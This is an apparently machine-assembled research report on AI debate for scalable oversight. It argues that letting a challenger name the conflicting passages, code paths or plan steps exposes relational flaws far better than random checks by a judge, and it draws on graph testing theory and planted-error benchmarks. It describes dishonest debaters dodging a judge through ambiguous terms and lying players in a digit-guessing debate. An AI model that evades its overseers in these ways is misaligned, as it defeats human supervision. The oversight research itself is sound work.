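# Letting a challenger name the flawed pair or path instead of sampling at random

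## Flaws that lie between parts, and why random checks miss them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check unaided. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. When developers use debate for training, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines, the judge's verdict determines the reward, and they hope honesty wins often enough for the models to learn it. The theoretical case rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving a problem takes. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarizes it, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time (time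 bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone.

Experiments have often deliberately limited what the judge can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that in most early work with language models, the debaters had a whole text and the judge saw only short verified quotations from it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people judging claims about little-known technologies were 41.3% accurate before the debate and 57.6% accurate after it. But weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings,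 and some did worse.

Seeing only a small part of the artifact, the object in dispute, is most limiting when the artifact is large, such as a novel, a codebase or a plan. A unit is one part of it that a reader can take alone, such as a passage, a function or a step. Some flaws sit inside one unit, but a relational flaw appears only to someone who reads two or more units together. A judge who picks units at random will rarely pick the right ones together. Instead, the challenger, the debater who claims that the artifact is flawed, can name the units in conflict and say how they conflict (a nomination). The defender, who claims that the artifact is sound, answers, and the judge checks only what the challenger named. Whether this is worth doing depends on how badly random reading does, which is mostly a counting problem.

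### Three examples

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of contradictions in stories written by language models. In one, a hospital receptionist opens a file that names her patient as Michael Johnson, but the patient's identity card later reads Robert Wilson. Neither passage is wrong on its own. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines the general case, a continuity error, as a proposition in the world of the story whose negation is implied by all the other propositions that hold there. The conflict may come from a single sentence two hundred pages earlier, or from a dozen scattered hints combined with what any reader knows about how long a sea voyage takes.

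The two halves of a contradiction are often far apart. Li, Guo and colleagues found that geographical contradictions spanned an average of 31.0% of the story's length and contradictions of absolute time spanned 29.7%, compared with 4.7% for confusions of narrative perspective. A judge who reads a run of consecutive pages therefore has a fair chance of noticing a perspective error but will probably miss a geographical contradiction.

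Security engineers call data from an untrusted source tainted until some function cleans it. A vulnerability exists where tainted data reaches a sink, a call that can do damage. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such a path in the media player mpv, where a format string came from a user-supplied URL and the code that looked like a guard was not one. Sometimes the path does not follow the function calls. *TaintRadar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding these flaws, gives the example of input that enters one PHP script and reaches another through a shared database, with no explicit data dependency between the scripts.

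Li, Zhang and colleagues took 138 functions with confirmed vulnerabilities and checked whether each function's body was enough to reveal the flaw. For 99 of them (71.7%), it was not. For example, one function in the communications library PJSIP reads a character from a buffer. Its body looks harmless, but the buffer's size is defined in an external structure, and a caller pushes the read position past the end. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the functions, so the share depends on that model's reading of the code, and the sample comes from a single corpus. Even allowing for a wide margin of error, a judge who sees one function at a time would be unable to detect a large share of real vulnerabilities.

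The flaw in the plan is the least obvious of the examples, because even pairs of steps look fine. Suppose a builder has a crew of five workers, and the schedule puts three steps in the same week, each of which needs two workers. Any two of the steps need only four workers, but all three need six. Researchers in project scheduling call such a group a forbidden set, which *A faster exact method for solving the robust multi-mode resource-constrained project scheduling* (2022) defines as a set of activities that only resource limits prevent from running in parallel. *A compact reformulation of the two-stage robust resource-constrained project scheduling problem* (2020) calls a forbidden set minimal if it contains no smaller forbidden set, as is true of the builder's three steps. A judge could therefore check every pair of steps, find no problem, and approve a schedule that the crew cannot carry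 out.

### A novel of 500 passages

In an invented example, a novel has 500 passages, and exactly one pair of them is contradictory. All figures for this example, here and below, are this report's own calculations. The quantity of interest is power, the probability that a checking procedure detects a flaw that is present.

Let the judge read m random passages and compare each with all the others. The first half of the contradiction falls in the sample with probability m/500. If it does, m − 1 places remain for the other 499 passages, so the second half falls in the sample with probability (m − 1)/499. Multiplying gives

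power = m(m − 1) / (500 × 499).

If the judge reads a tenth of the book (m = 50), this probability is 2,450/249,500, or about 1%. For 95% power, the judge must read nearly all of it (m = 488).

Even this overstates the judge's chance of catching a flaw, since the formula assumes that a reader who has seen both halves notices the clash. Li, Guo and colleagues tested something close to this assumption. They planted 1,000 inconsistencies in 200 stories and paid two professional web novelists to read every story in full and mark the errors. The novelists caught 171, and an automated checker built on a language model caught 550. The sampling formula therefore gives an upper limit, and human readers may fall well below it.

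Drawing pairs instead of passages does not help. The novel's 500 passages form 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs. If only one pair is contradictory and the judge draws k different pairs at random, the probability of catching it is k/124,750, so the judge needs about 118,500 draws to reach 95%. More contradictions reduce the number of draws needed, but less than proportionally. With ten contradictory pairs, the chance that k draws miss them all is close to (1 − k/124,750)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at about 32,300 draws, a little over a quarter of the number needed for one pair.

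A computer could compare all 124,750 pairs instead of sampling them. Sclar and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, in which a small model checks every ordered pair of sentences in a story for contradictions. But the comparisons have to be very accurate. A model that wrongly flags one consistent pair in a thousand would give the judge about 125 false alarms alongside the one true contradiction. A complete search of pairs also finds only flaws that show up in pairs, so it would miss the flaw in the builder's schedule.

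### Triples and paths

If a flaw involves k units, the chance that a random sample includes all of them is roughly (m/n)^k, where m is the number of units sampled and n is the number in the artifact. Reading a random tenth of a 500-step plan catches a given conflict among three steps about 0.095% of the time. The plan has 20.7 million triples of steps. For a 95% chance of catching the conflict, a judge would need to check about 19.7 million random triples or read 492 of the 500 steps. The plan has more than 2.5 billion combinations of four steps.

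If every function in a program calls three others, the number of call chains from one entry point triples with each further call, giving 59,049 chains of ten calls and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Real programs are less regular, and many chains run through the same functions. The judge still can't skip the overlapping chains, because a step that cleans the input may lie on one route to the dangerous call but not on another, and only the route without it is a vulnerability.

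Unlike a novel, code comes with a map of which parts connect to which. In the sample of Li, Zhang and colleagues, the missing evidence most often lay inside a function that the vulnerable one calls (60% of cases), followed by validation on the caller's side (19%). A judge who reads a suspect function together with its immediate neighbours would therefore do much better than one who reads random functions. Conventional static analysis goes further by automatically tracing data from source to sink, but only where experts have written rules for the language and the kind of flaw. The (m/n)^k figure applies to a judge with no idea where to look, so it is close to correct for a long novel but too pessimistic for a well-mapped codebase with a known class of bug.

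### Where random sampling does well

Random checks can work, depending on how many flawed combinations there are and how they are arranged. The table uses the same 500-passage novel and varies only its contradictions (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Contradictions in the novel | Power from 50 random passages, all compared | Random passages for 95% power | Random pairs for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
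| One pair | 1% | 488 | 118,500 |
| Ten separate pairs | 9% | 250 | 32,300 |
| One passage that contradicts 100 others | 10% | 475 | 3,700 |
| 1% of all pairs, scattered | over 99.9% | 25 | 300 |

Random sampling works well in the bottom row. If one pair in a hundred is contradictory, about 300 random pairs will almost surely include one, even in a novel ten times as long. A judge who only wants to know whether a book is full of contradictions can find out with a few hundred checks.

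An in-between case is a single bad passage that conflicts with a hundred others, such as a chapter that puts the war in the wrong decade. The number of pairs to check falls by a factor of about thirty, but the number of passages to read hardly falls. A sample can reveal the flaw only if it includes the bad passage, and 50 random passages include it one time in ten.

A judge that samples passages at random should compare each one with all the others it reads, which requires no extra reading. Fifty passages read as 25 separate pairs give 25 comparisons, while the same fifty all compared with one another give 1,225. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of passages read, and the power to detect the single contradictory pair rises from 0.02% to 1%. The table's two middle columns already assume this method. It is the best that random sampling can do, but it still misses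 a single contradictory pair about 99% of the time.

### Triangle-free graphs

Mathematicians have worked out a version of this problem exactly. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges linking some pairs of them. A triangle is three vertices that are all linked to each other. If the vertices stand for units and the edges for some relation between them, a triangle represents a flaw that can be seen only by looking at three units together. The question is whether random inspection can distinguish a graph with no triangles from one with many.

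"Plenty" here means ε-far. A graph with n vertices is ε-far from triangle-free if destroying every triangle requires deleting at least εn² edges. A tester examines a random sample of vertices and the edges among them. It must accept triangle-free graphs and reject ε-far graphs, each with probability at least 2/3, and may give either answer for graphs in between. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) compares the method to election polling, where the sample size depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the electorate.

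Such a poll works for triangles because of the triangle removal lemma, which Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s. For every ε there is a δ greater than zero such that any graph with at most δn³ triangles can be made triangle-free by removing at most εn² edges. It follows that a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free contains at least δn³ triangles, a fixed share of all triples however large n is. *Graph removal lemmas* (Conlon and Fox, 2012) describes the resulting test, which draws 2/δ random triples and rejects if any is a triangle. On an ε-far graph, the chance that every draw misses is at most (1 − δ)^(2/δ), which is below e⁻², or about 14%.

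The lemma is less obvious than it looks. *Corners in Quasirandom Groups via Sparse Mixing* (2024) gives a clearer equivalent form: a graph with εn² triangles, no two of which share an edge, must contain at least δn³ triangles in all. Putting that many separate triangles into a graph inevitably creates many more, formed from edges of different triangles.

The problem is that δ has to be very small, because a graph can be built with very few accidental triangles. In the extreme design, every edge lies in exactly one triangle, so there are no accidental ones. Removing every triangle then takes a separate deletion for each, but a random triple among n vertices is a triangle with probability at most 1/(n − 2), which for 500 vertices is 1 in 498 (own arithmetic). The removal lemma implies that such graphs must become sparser as n grows, but they do so slowly, and mathematicians use them to show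 how small δ has to be. *An improved construction for the triangle removal lemma* (Hunter, 2025) gives the best construction so far. It shows that δ is at most ε raised to the power C·log₂(1/ε), with C approaching 1.66 as ε shrinks.

Triangle-freeness has no efficient test because the exponent in Hunter's bound itself grows as ε shrinks. Write ε as 2⁻ᵏ. A sample size polynomial in 1/ε, of degree p, grows like 2 to the power pk. Hunter's bound makes 1/δ grow at least like 2 to the power 1.66k², leaving aside lower-order terms, so 1/δ eventually exceeds any polynomial in 1/ε. *Testing perfection is hard* (Alon and Fox, 2011) uses the scarcity of triangles to bound the sample size. In the hard graphs, d random vertices contain at most about δd³ triangles on average. A tester that never rejects a triangle-free graph can reject only when its sample contains a triangle, so d must be at least of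 the order of the cube root of 1/δ, which also grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. Gishboliner and Shapira's survey lists triangle-freeness among the properties with no polynomial tester.

The number of samples needed may be far larger. The best known upper bound on 1/δ is a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows with log(1/ε), and whether a smaller bound holds is a major open problem. The result also requires the judge to be able to compare all pairs within a sample. If the tester receives single random edges and cannot choose vertices, the number of samples also grows with the size of the graph. *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* (2026) proves a lower bound of about n^(4/3) samples for this case.

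Some flaws between parts are easier to detect by sampling than triangles are. Noga Alon showed that the absence of a fixed pattern has a polynomial tester exactly when the pattern is bipartite, meaning that its vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups, as in a square but not a triangle. Three-colourability, which is like asking whether exams can fit into three time slots without clashes, also has a polynomial tester.

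All of these theorems also concern graphs that are far from sound. A graph with a single triangle becomes triangle-free when one edge is deleted, so a tester may accept it and still meet its guarantee. The novel with one contradictory pair is also close to sound, so no result about testers helps its judge.

Someone who already knows of a triangle can prove the flaw without random sampling. Gishboliner and Shapira (2016), in *Removal Lemmas with Polynomial Bounds*, call a small subgraph that breaks the rule a "witness" to the failure of the whole graph. In an artifact, a witness is a set of units that, read together, are enough to prove the flaw. For triangle-freeness, the witness is three vertices, and the judge checks only the three edges between them, however large the graph is and however few triangles it contains. Finding the witness can take much more work. In a graph of 500 vertices,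 it may mean going through all 20.7 million triples, which is trivial for a computer when the relation is an edge in a table but much harder when it is a contradiction between passages of prose.

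## What a challenger submits, and what it proves

Novels, codebases and plans don't come with a table of edges the way graphs do. The challenger therefore has to specify both the units and the relation between them, in words the defender cannot reinterpret afterwards.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates held at OpenAI in late 2019, in which people argued about physics puzzles in short messages before a judge who found the puzzles confusing. The dishonest debater often ignored a request to focus on one step, or pretended not to understand it. The researchers then tried stricter rules, under which one narrow claim decided the debate, but debaters could still evade challenges by using ambiguous terms. One argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement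 increases if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the combined displacement of ice and air increases, which it does not. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that step true.

The iceberg argument also has a relational flaw. Each step is true under some reading of "the iceberg", but no single reading makes both true. To expose this, an opponent has to quote both steps and say which meaning of "the iceberg" makes each one true.

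### The parts of a nomination

A usable nomination gives the exact location of each unit, a verbatim quotation from each, the relation the challenger claims between them, and the rule this relation breaks. The judge needs almost no effort to check the locations and quotations, because a program can compare them with the artifact character by character. Barnes and colleagues' rules included a similar guarantee. A debater could refer to an earlier piece of text by number, and the judge could trust that the number led to exactly that text.

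The relation and the rule both require judgment. The rule is easy to forget, but many odd-looking relations are harmless unless they break one. For example, three steps in the same week are a flaw only if something limits how much the builder can do in a week.

A form of this kind already exists for stories. The automated checker of Li, Guo and colleagues must return the offending sentence and the sentence it conflicts with, the location of each, the story element involved, the type of error and a short explanation. In the "two-way localization" task of Sclar and colleagues, a model names only the sentences that contain the error and the sentences that establish the fact they contradict. These answers are easy to score without grading a free-text explanation, but a judge without an answer key needs the explanation too.

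A fully completed form can still be wrong about the relation. Sclar and colleagues used language models to plant contradictions in about 300 stories. A story went forward if a model that saw only the altered lines found a contradiction in at least four of five attempts. At least three human annotators then read each story with the proposed error pointed out. A majority accepted the error in 207 stories, about 70%. In the other 30%, most annotators did not see a contradiction, even though the locations were exact and an explanation was attached.

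The table shows one nomination for each shape of flaw. The story example comes from the template that Li, Guo and colleagues give their checker. The code and plan examples are invented.

| | Pair in a story | Path in code | Subgraph in a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Chapter 2, paragraph 15; chapter 8, paragraph 4 | `show_order`, line 12; `find_order`, line 40; `run`, line 8 | Steps 14, 31 and 52; crew sheet, line 3 |
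| Quotations | "Even a single major spell drains..."; "Sarah effortlessly cast three high-level..." | `find_order(request.args["ref"])`; `run("... WHERE ref='" + ref + "'")`; `cursor.execute(sql)` | "Mon–Wed, 2 workers"; "Tue–Thu, 2 workers"; "Wed–Fri, 2 workers"; "Crew: 5" |
| Claimed relation | Sarah's three spells are major spells, and they do not drain her | Text from a web request reaches a database command, and no quoted line cleans it | All three steps run on Wednesday and together need six workers |
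| Rule broken | The story's own law of magic | Untrusted text must not become part of a command | No day may need more workers than the crew has |

In the story, the nomination depends on reading a "high-level" spell as a "major" one. The challenger should state this interpretation, because it is the first thing a defender will dispute. A challenger can also easily quote too little. In another example from Li, Guo and colleagues, a grandmother labelled a box as donations from 1983, and the speaker later says she donated the things when the speaker was in middle school. The two lines conflict only if the speaker was not in middle school in 1983, so a complete nomination needs a third passage that establishes the speaker's age.

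In the code, the challenger has to quote every link in the path, because the judge cannot rule out that a missing function cleans the text. The claim that nothing cleans the text covers only the quoted lines, so the judge can confirm it by reading them, at least when the path is short.

In the plan, each step is a vertex, and an edge joins two steps that overlap in time. The three steps form a triangle, but to establish a flaw the judge also needs the line that gives the crew size. This witness therefore has four units, the three steps and that line.

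### One witness against every pair

A challenger can prove that the 500-passage novel contains a contradiction by submitting one pair of passages that contradict each other. To prove that it contains none, a defender must show that all 124,750 pairs are consistent. Logicians call a "there is" claim existential and a "for every" claim universal, and denying either one gives the other.

In a debate over a contradiction, the challenger has to produce a witness, meaning two specific parts of the novel that contradict each other. The defender only has to answer that witness, not prove the whole novel consistent. If the judge rejects the nomination, they have cleared only that pair and have not read any of the others.

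Naming a flawed pair or path takes far less work than searching for one. Identifying one of 124,750 pairs takes 17 bits, or the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions. Identifying one of the 20.7 million triples of steps in a 500-step plan takes 25 bits, and one of the 59,049 chains of ten calls takes 16 (own arithmetic). The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number only doubles the bits needed.

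Reading the two passages the pointer leads to takes longer than reading the pointer itself. If the novel has 100,000 words and each passage has about 200, the judge reads about 400 words, which takes under two minutes at 250 words a minute. Reading the whole book would take nearly seven hours (own arithmetic).

### Cross-examination of a circuit

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. It defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the input and transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict whatever the opponent does. The debaters may write as much as they like, since only the bits the judge reads are counted.

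Their basic protocol concerns a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired, but the debaters disagree about its final output. Alice claims it is 0, and Bob claims it is 1. The protocol runs as follows.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
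2. Bob either accepts or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can simply name that gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of the gate he named and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate is wrong, or if it is the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

For a circuit with s gates, the pointer takes log₂(s) bits and the three values take three more, for a total of log₂(s) + 3. A circuit with a million gates needs 23 bits (own arithmetic).

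The protocol works because a false output leaves at least one gate whose written value contradicts its inputs. Suppose a circuit has four input bits, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two bits, gate 2 is the OR of the last two, and gate 3 is the AND of gates 1 and 2. All three gates output 1, but Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0. If she writes 1, 1, 0 for the gates, Bob names gate 3, because 1 AND 1 is not 0. If she writes 0, 1, 0, gate 3 follows from what she wrote, but Bob can name gate 1, whose inputs are both 1. The same holds in any circuit, because the first gate where she writes a false value has correct inputs, and its written value contradicts them. If Alice is right and writes the true values, every gate follows from its inputs and Bob has nothing to name.

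The challenger names a gate and its two inputs, because a lone 0 or 1 is never absurd by itself and the judge has to check how the values relate. Random checks would do badly because Alice can confine the error to a single gate. A judge who checked 1,000 random gates out of a million would find the error one time in a thousand (own arithmetic).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol in which the debaters instead trace a path down through the circuit from the final gate. At an AND gate that Alice says is 0, she names an input that she says is 0. At an OR gate that she says is 0, Bob names an input that he says is 1. The path ends at a bit of the original input, which the judge can look up. The judge needs at most one bit per level of the circuit, plus one. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, that is about 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for pointing straight at the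 fault (own arithmetic).

The main theorem extends the result well beyond circuits to PSPACE/poly, a wider version of PSPACE in which the computer also receives a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input. It states that the questions in PSPACE/poly are exactly those a debate can settle while the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input. In the harder half of the proof, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, which might take the judge a long time to evaluate. Then Alice writes out every step of the judge's evaluation, and Bob names one faulty step. The judge checks that step instead of evaluating the debate.

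No protocol can do much better. Suppose the judge reads bits one at a time and uses each answer to decide where to look next. With q reads, the judge can reach at most 2^q places across all possible answers. If the verdict can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes 20 reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with n such bits, a judge who may read at random and err up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 reads.

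The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Alice can evaluate anything and Bob always finds the fault if there is one. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when debaters have limited power, and whether debates between real language models come close to it. The paper also measures the judge's work by counting bits, which is fair for a gate because the judge only has to look up a two-input rule, but a passage of prose has no such rule.

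*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives a version for computations that involve chance. The challenger follows the computation as it unfolds and either accepts each step or stops the debate and disputes the claim then under discussion. The judge rules on that claim alone, with help from a source of answers that may itself be random. This challenger has to object when the fault occurs, while Bob can read the full list of gate values before he picks one.

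Barnes and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different mechanism, in which the challenger questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what has happened since. A copy of the iceberg debater would therefore have to define "the iceberg" without being told which step was under attack. This questioning is good preparation for a nomination because it gives the challenger a fixed definition to quote.

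Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that debate relies on one of the two AI models being truthful. They drop that assumption for "robust" computations, whose final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the intermediate answers change. A model that claims a false final answer then has to falsify more than that fraction, so random checks will catch it. In their experiment, the judge made a median of about 76 queries on circuits that would take up to 67 million queries to evaluate directly. Alice's computation, by contrast, is fragile. A single faulty gate is enough to change the final answer, so the judge needs Bob to name that gate.

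### How large a witness has to be

The witnesses so far have been small. Whether a flaw has a small witness depends on the kind of flaw, and mathematicians have found the exact limit for some kinds.

Suppose a plan must satisfy three linear constraints: testing and writing together take at most ten hours, testing takes at least six, and writing takes at least five. Any two of these can be met together, but all three cannot, because six and five make eleven. In general, if finitely many linear constraints in d variables cannot all be met, then some d + 1 or fewer of them already conflict. With two variables, as here, that means at most three constraints. This follows from a theorem of Eduard Helly about convex sets, which are shapes without dents or holes. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space share a point, then all of them do. The theorem applies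 because each linear constraint allows a convex set of values, and a workable plan is a point that all the sets share.

The bound does not depend on the number of constraints. An impossible budget with 20 variables and 10,000 constraints has a witness of at most 21 constraints. But if the variables must be whole numbers, as when they count workers, the bound rises from d + 1 to 2^d. For 20 variables that is 1,048,576, which is more than the budget's 10,000 constraints, so the bound guarantees nothing (own arithmetic). The d + 1 bound is also not much help when d is large. A schedule with a separate start time for each of 500 steps has 500 variables, so the bound is 501, although many real conflicts, like the builder's, involve only a few steps.

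Helly's theorem also simplifies the builder's nomination. Each step occupies an unbroken stretch of time, which is a convex set in one dimension, so if every two stretches overlap, they all share some moment. The judge can therefore confirm that all three steps are running on some day by checking the overlaps two at a time.

Some flaws have no small witness. In the exam timetable example, the vertices are exams, and an edge joins any two that share a student. The graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours, here time slots, that keeps linked exams apart. Erdős (1962) proved in *On Circuits and Subgraphs of Chromatic Graphs* that for any number k, there are large graphs that need k slots even though every piece containing up to a fixed fraction of the vertices needs at most three. A school that claims three slots are enough may therefore need ten, and a challenger could submit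 thousands of its exams without showing that three are too few.

Erdős had shown earlier that a graph can need many colours and yet have no short cycles. Any piece of such a graph that is smaller than its shortest cycle contains no cycle, so two colours are enough for that piece. But he proved in the 1962 paper that a graph on n vertices that needs four colours always has a cycle shorter than 1 + 2 log₂(n), which means at most 18 vertices long if the graph has 500 (own arithmetic). That cycle can't serve as a witness that the graph needs four colours, because three colours are enough for any cycle.

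Erdős's result is compatible with the existence of an efficient random test for three-colourability, because that test only has to reject graphs that are far from three-colourable. The graphs in his proof have a number of edges proportional to n, so deleting them all is a small change when measured against n². His result is also about very large graphs. The pieces in his proof contain less than a millionth of the vertices, and he did not try to improve that figure, so the result gives no guarantee for a school with 500 exams.

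The challenger can get around the missing witness by requiring the defender to produce a three-slot timetable, which exists if three slots are enough. If three are too few, every such timetable puts two linked exams in the same slot, and the challenger names that pair, so the judge checks only one edge. This is cross-examination again, with a timetable in place of the gate values. It also works for the linear constraints, even if the variables must be whole numbers. The defender proposes a value for every variable, and the challenger names one constraint that the values violate. This shifts the work to the defender, who may have to solve a very hard problem to find a valid timetable even when one exists.

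A slow drift of tone or pacing in a novel is hard to place on this scale. An abrupt change is easy to place because a challenger can show it with two passages. The template of Li, Guo and colleagues gives the example of a solemn funeral in one paragraph and a man slipping on a banana peel in the next. But suppose a comedy darkens a little in each chapter until it reads like a tragedy. Any two neighbouring chapters match in tone. The first and last chapters differ sharply, but they prove only that the tone changed, as it often does in good novels. A reader would need most of the chapters in between to judge whether the story earned the change.

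Drift thus resembles Erdős's graphs in that small pieces look fine. But it leaves traces in nearly every chapter, so a judge who reads twenty random passages in order will probably notice it. For pacing, the defender can also list how many days of the story each chapter covers, and the challenger can name a chapter where the figure is wrong. The judge can then assess the pacing from this table without reading the book. Tone has no agreed unit, so a table of it would only collect the defender's opinions.

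Some evidence suggests that flaws in this family are harder to name. On planted errors, the checker of Li, Guo and colleagues found 35% of those in narrative and style, compared with 55% overall. Of the errors it reported in this category, 92% were real, so it failed mainly by missing errors. The category mixes tone and style with confusions of perspective, which are usually local, so the 35% figure is only a rough guide to drift.

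### Flaws of absence

If a letter arrives in chapter 3 of a novel, the heroine hides it unopened, and it never comes up again, critics call this an unresolved storyline. Li, Guo and colleagues list it among their error types as an abandoned plot element. Their form has a field for the conflicting passage, to be filled in "if applicable", but the letter has no conflicting passage to quote.

The claim that a thread is never resolved differs in logical form from a claim of contradiction, because it covers every passage after the one that opens the thread. The challenger can quote the opening, but no short quotation can prove that every later passage fails to resolve it. If the thread does have a resolution, the defender can refute the claim by naming it.

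So the defender has to find the other half. The challenger nominates the passage where the letter arrives, which takes 9 bits in a novel of 500 passages. The defender replies by naming a passage or link, called a counter-nomination, which takes another 9 bits (own arithmetic). The judge reads the two passages and decides whether the second resolves the first. If the defender names nothing, the judge concludes that the thread is loose. This verdict is only as reliable as the defender's search, because the judge has not read the rest of the book.

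The judge's decision may still be difficult. If the heroine burns the letter unread in chapter 40, readers will disagree about whether that resolves the plot thread or dodges it. The defender may also need to cite several passages, for instance when the letter's contents emerge from hints in three chapters. The exchange guarantees only that the disagreement is narrowed to text short enough for the judge to read.

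The same exchange works for plans. If a step requires a permit, the challenger can claim that no earlier step obtains one. The defender then names the step that does, if there is one, and the judge checks that it obtains the right permit in time.

Code often allows the challenger to do more. Suppose a function opens a file and must close it again. The defender could name a line that closes it, but the program may reach that line on some paths and skip it on others. The challenger therefore names a complete path, from the opening of the file to the end of the function, along which it claims the file is never closed. If the path is twelve lines long, the judge can check the claim by reading those lines instead of the whole program.

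A contradiction in fiction is also partly a flaw of absence, because Sarah's three effortless spells contradict the law of magic in chapter 2 only if nothing in the book explains them. Li, Guo and colleagues treat every passage as either consistent or contradictory, but acknowledge that some apparent contradictions are deliberate, such as those that set up a surprise ending. If chapter 11 reveals that Sarah was wearing a stolen amulet, the two quoted passages are no longer a witness, whereas a triangle in a graph remains a triangle whatever else the graph contains. The defender has to name chapter 11, and the judge then reads three passages instead of two.

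## How much detection a nomination adds

Two probabilities decide whether a nomination exposes the one contradictory pair in the 500-passage novel. The hit rate, r, is the probability that the challenger nominates a real flaw when there is one. The confirmation rate, s, is the probability that the judge accepts a nomination that is correct. The contradiction comes to light only if the challenger finds it and the judge then agrees, so

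power of one nomination = r × s.

Suppose the same judge instead checks k random pairs out of the M pairs in the novel. The contradictory pair is among them with probability k/M, and the judge recognizes it with probability s, so

power of k random checks = (k/M) × s.

One nomination and k random checks are equally likely to expose the contradiction when k = r × M. With M = 124,750, r = 0.8 and s = 0.9, a nomination exposes it 72% of the time, and the judge would have to check 99,800 random pairs to match that (own arithmetic). A challenger who doesn't know where the flaw is can only pick a pair at random, with a 1/M chance of hitting the flawed one, so that nomination is equivalent to one random check.

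Nominating a flaw saves the judge work only because the challenger has already searched for it. A challenger who reads a random tenth of the novel has a 1% chance of seeing both halves of the contradiction, the same as a judge who reads that much. Similarly, a challenger who reads code one function at a time misses the same vulnerabilities as a judge who reads it that way.

The confirmation rate cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for nominated and random pairs, and it may not be. The judge gets quotations and an explanation with a nominated pair but not with a random one. If the judge recognized an unexplained contradiction only 60% of the time, even checking every pair in the novel would expose it less often than the nomination does. The defender's reply could also lower the rate for nominated pairs by persuading the judge to reject a correct nomination.

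The gap is smaller when measured in passages read instead of pairs checked. A judge who compares each passage with all the others read so far must read about 448 of the 500 to have an 80% chance of seeing both halves of the flawed pair, while the nomination requires reading two (own arithmetic).

The advantage shrinks quickly as flaws become more common. If 1% of all pairs were contradictory, the same nomination would be worth about 141 random checks. The advantage grows when each flaw involves more units. If a 500-step plan has one conflict among its 20.7 million triples of steps, a nomination with r = 0.8 is worth about 16.6 million random checks (own arithmetic). But a challenger who finds 80% of contradictory pairs may find a much smaller share of conflicting triples, so the value of nominating depends on how much r falls as the search gets harder.

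### Choosing the pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) measured how much a judge gains when debaters choose the evidence. They trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random non-blank pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The network then judged debates between two players who saw the whole image, one of whom had to be honest while the other had to lie. Each player claimed a digit at the start, and they took turns revealing non-blank pixels, three each. The winner was the player whose digit the network rated as more likely.

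The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was right on 48.2% of images when the pixels were random and 85.2% when the debaters chose them. Those four chosen pixels helped the judge more than six random ones, even though the liar chose half of them. The judge had an easier choice in the debates, between two digits instead of ten, but the researchers partly offset this by playing a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counting the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

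About half of the gain depended on the players committing to a digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar could win with any wrong answer, and the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A nomination therefore has to state the claimed relation before the exchange begins.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only inked pixels. The flaw in a false 8 was missing ink, and the honest player could not prove it without revealing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

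The players in this experiment had large advantages over a real challenger. They were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score each result, so they could predict the judge's response to almost any set of pixels. Both players had this access, so it did not directly favour honesty. But the honest player also started with the right digit and the whole small image, which left it nothing to find. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how much well-chosen pixels help a limited judge, but not about r.

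### Planted contradictions

Researchers estimate r by planting flaws in a text and counting how many a model finds. The shortest test texts here are the stories that Sclar and colleagues altered. A model gets credit on a flawed story only if it names at least one sentence from each side of the contradiction, which is close to what a nomination requires. It gets credit on a sound story if it reports no error.

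| | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Human readers | 0.68 | – |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Comparing every pair of sentences in isolation | 0.04 | 0.00 |

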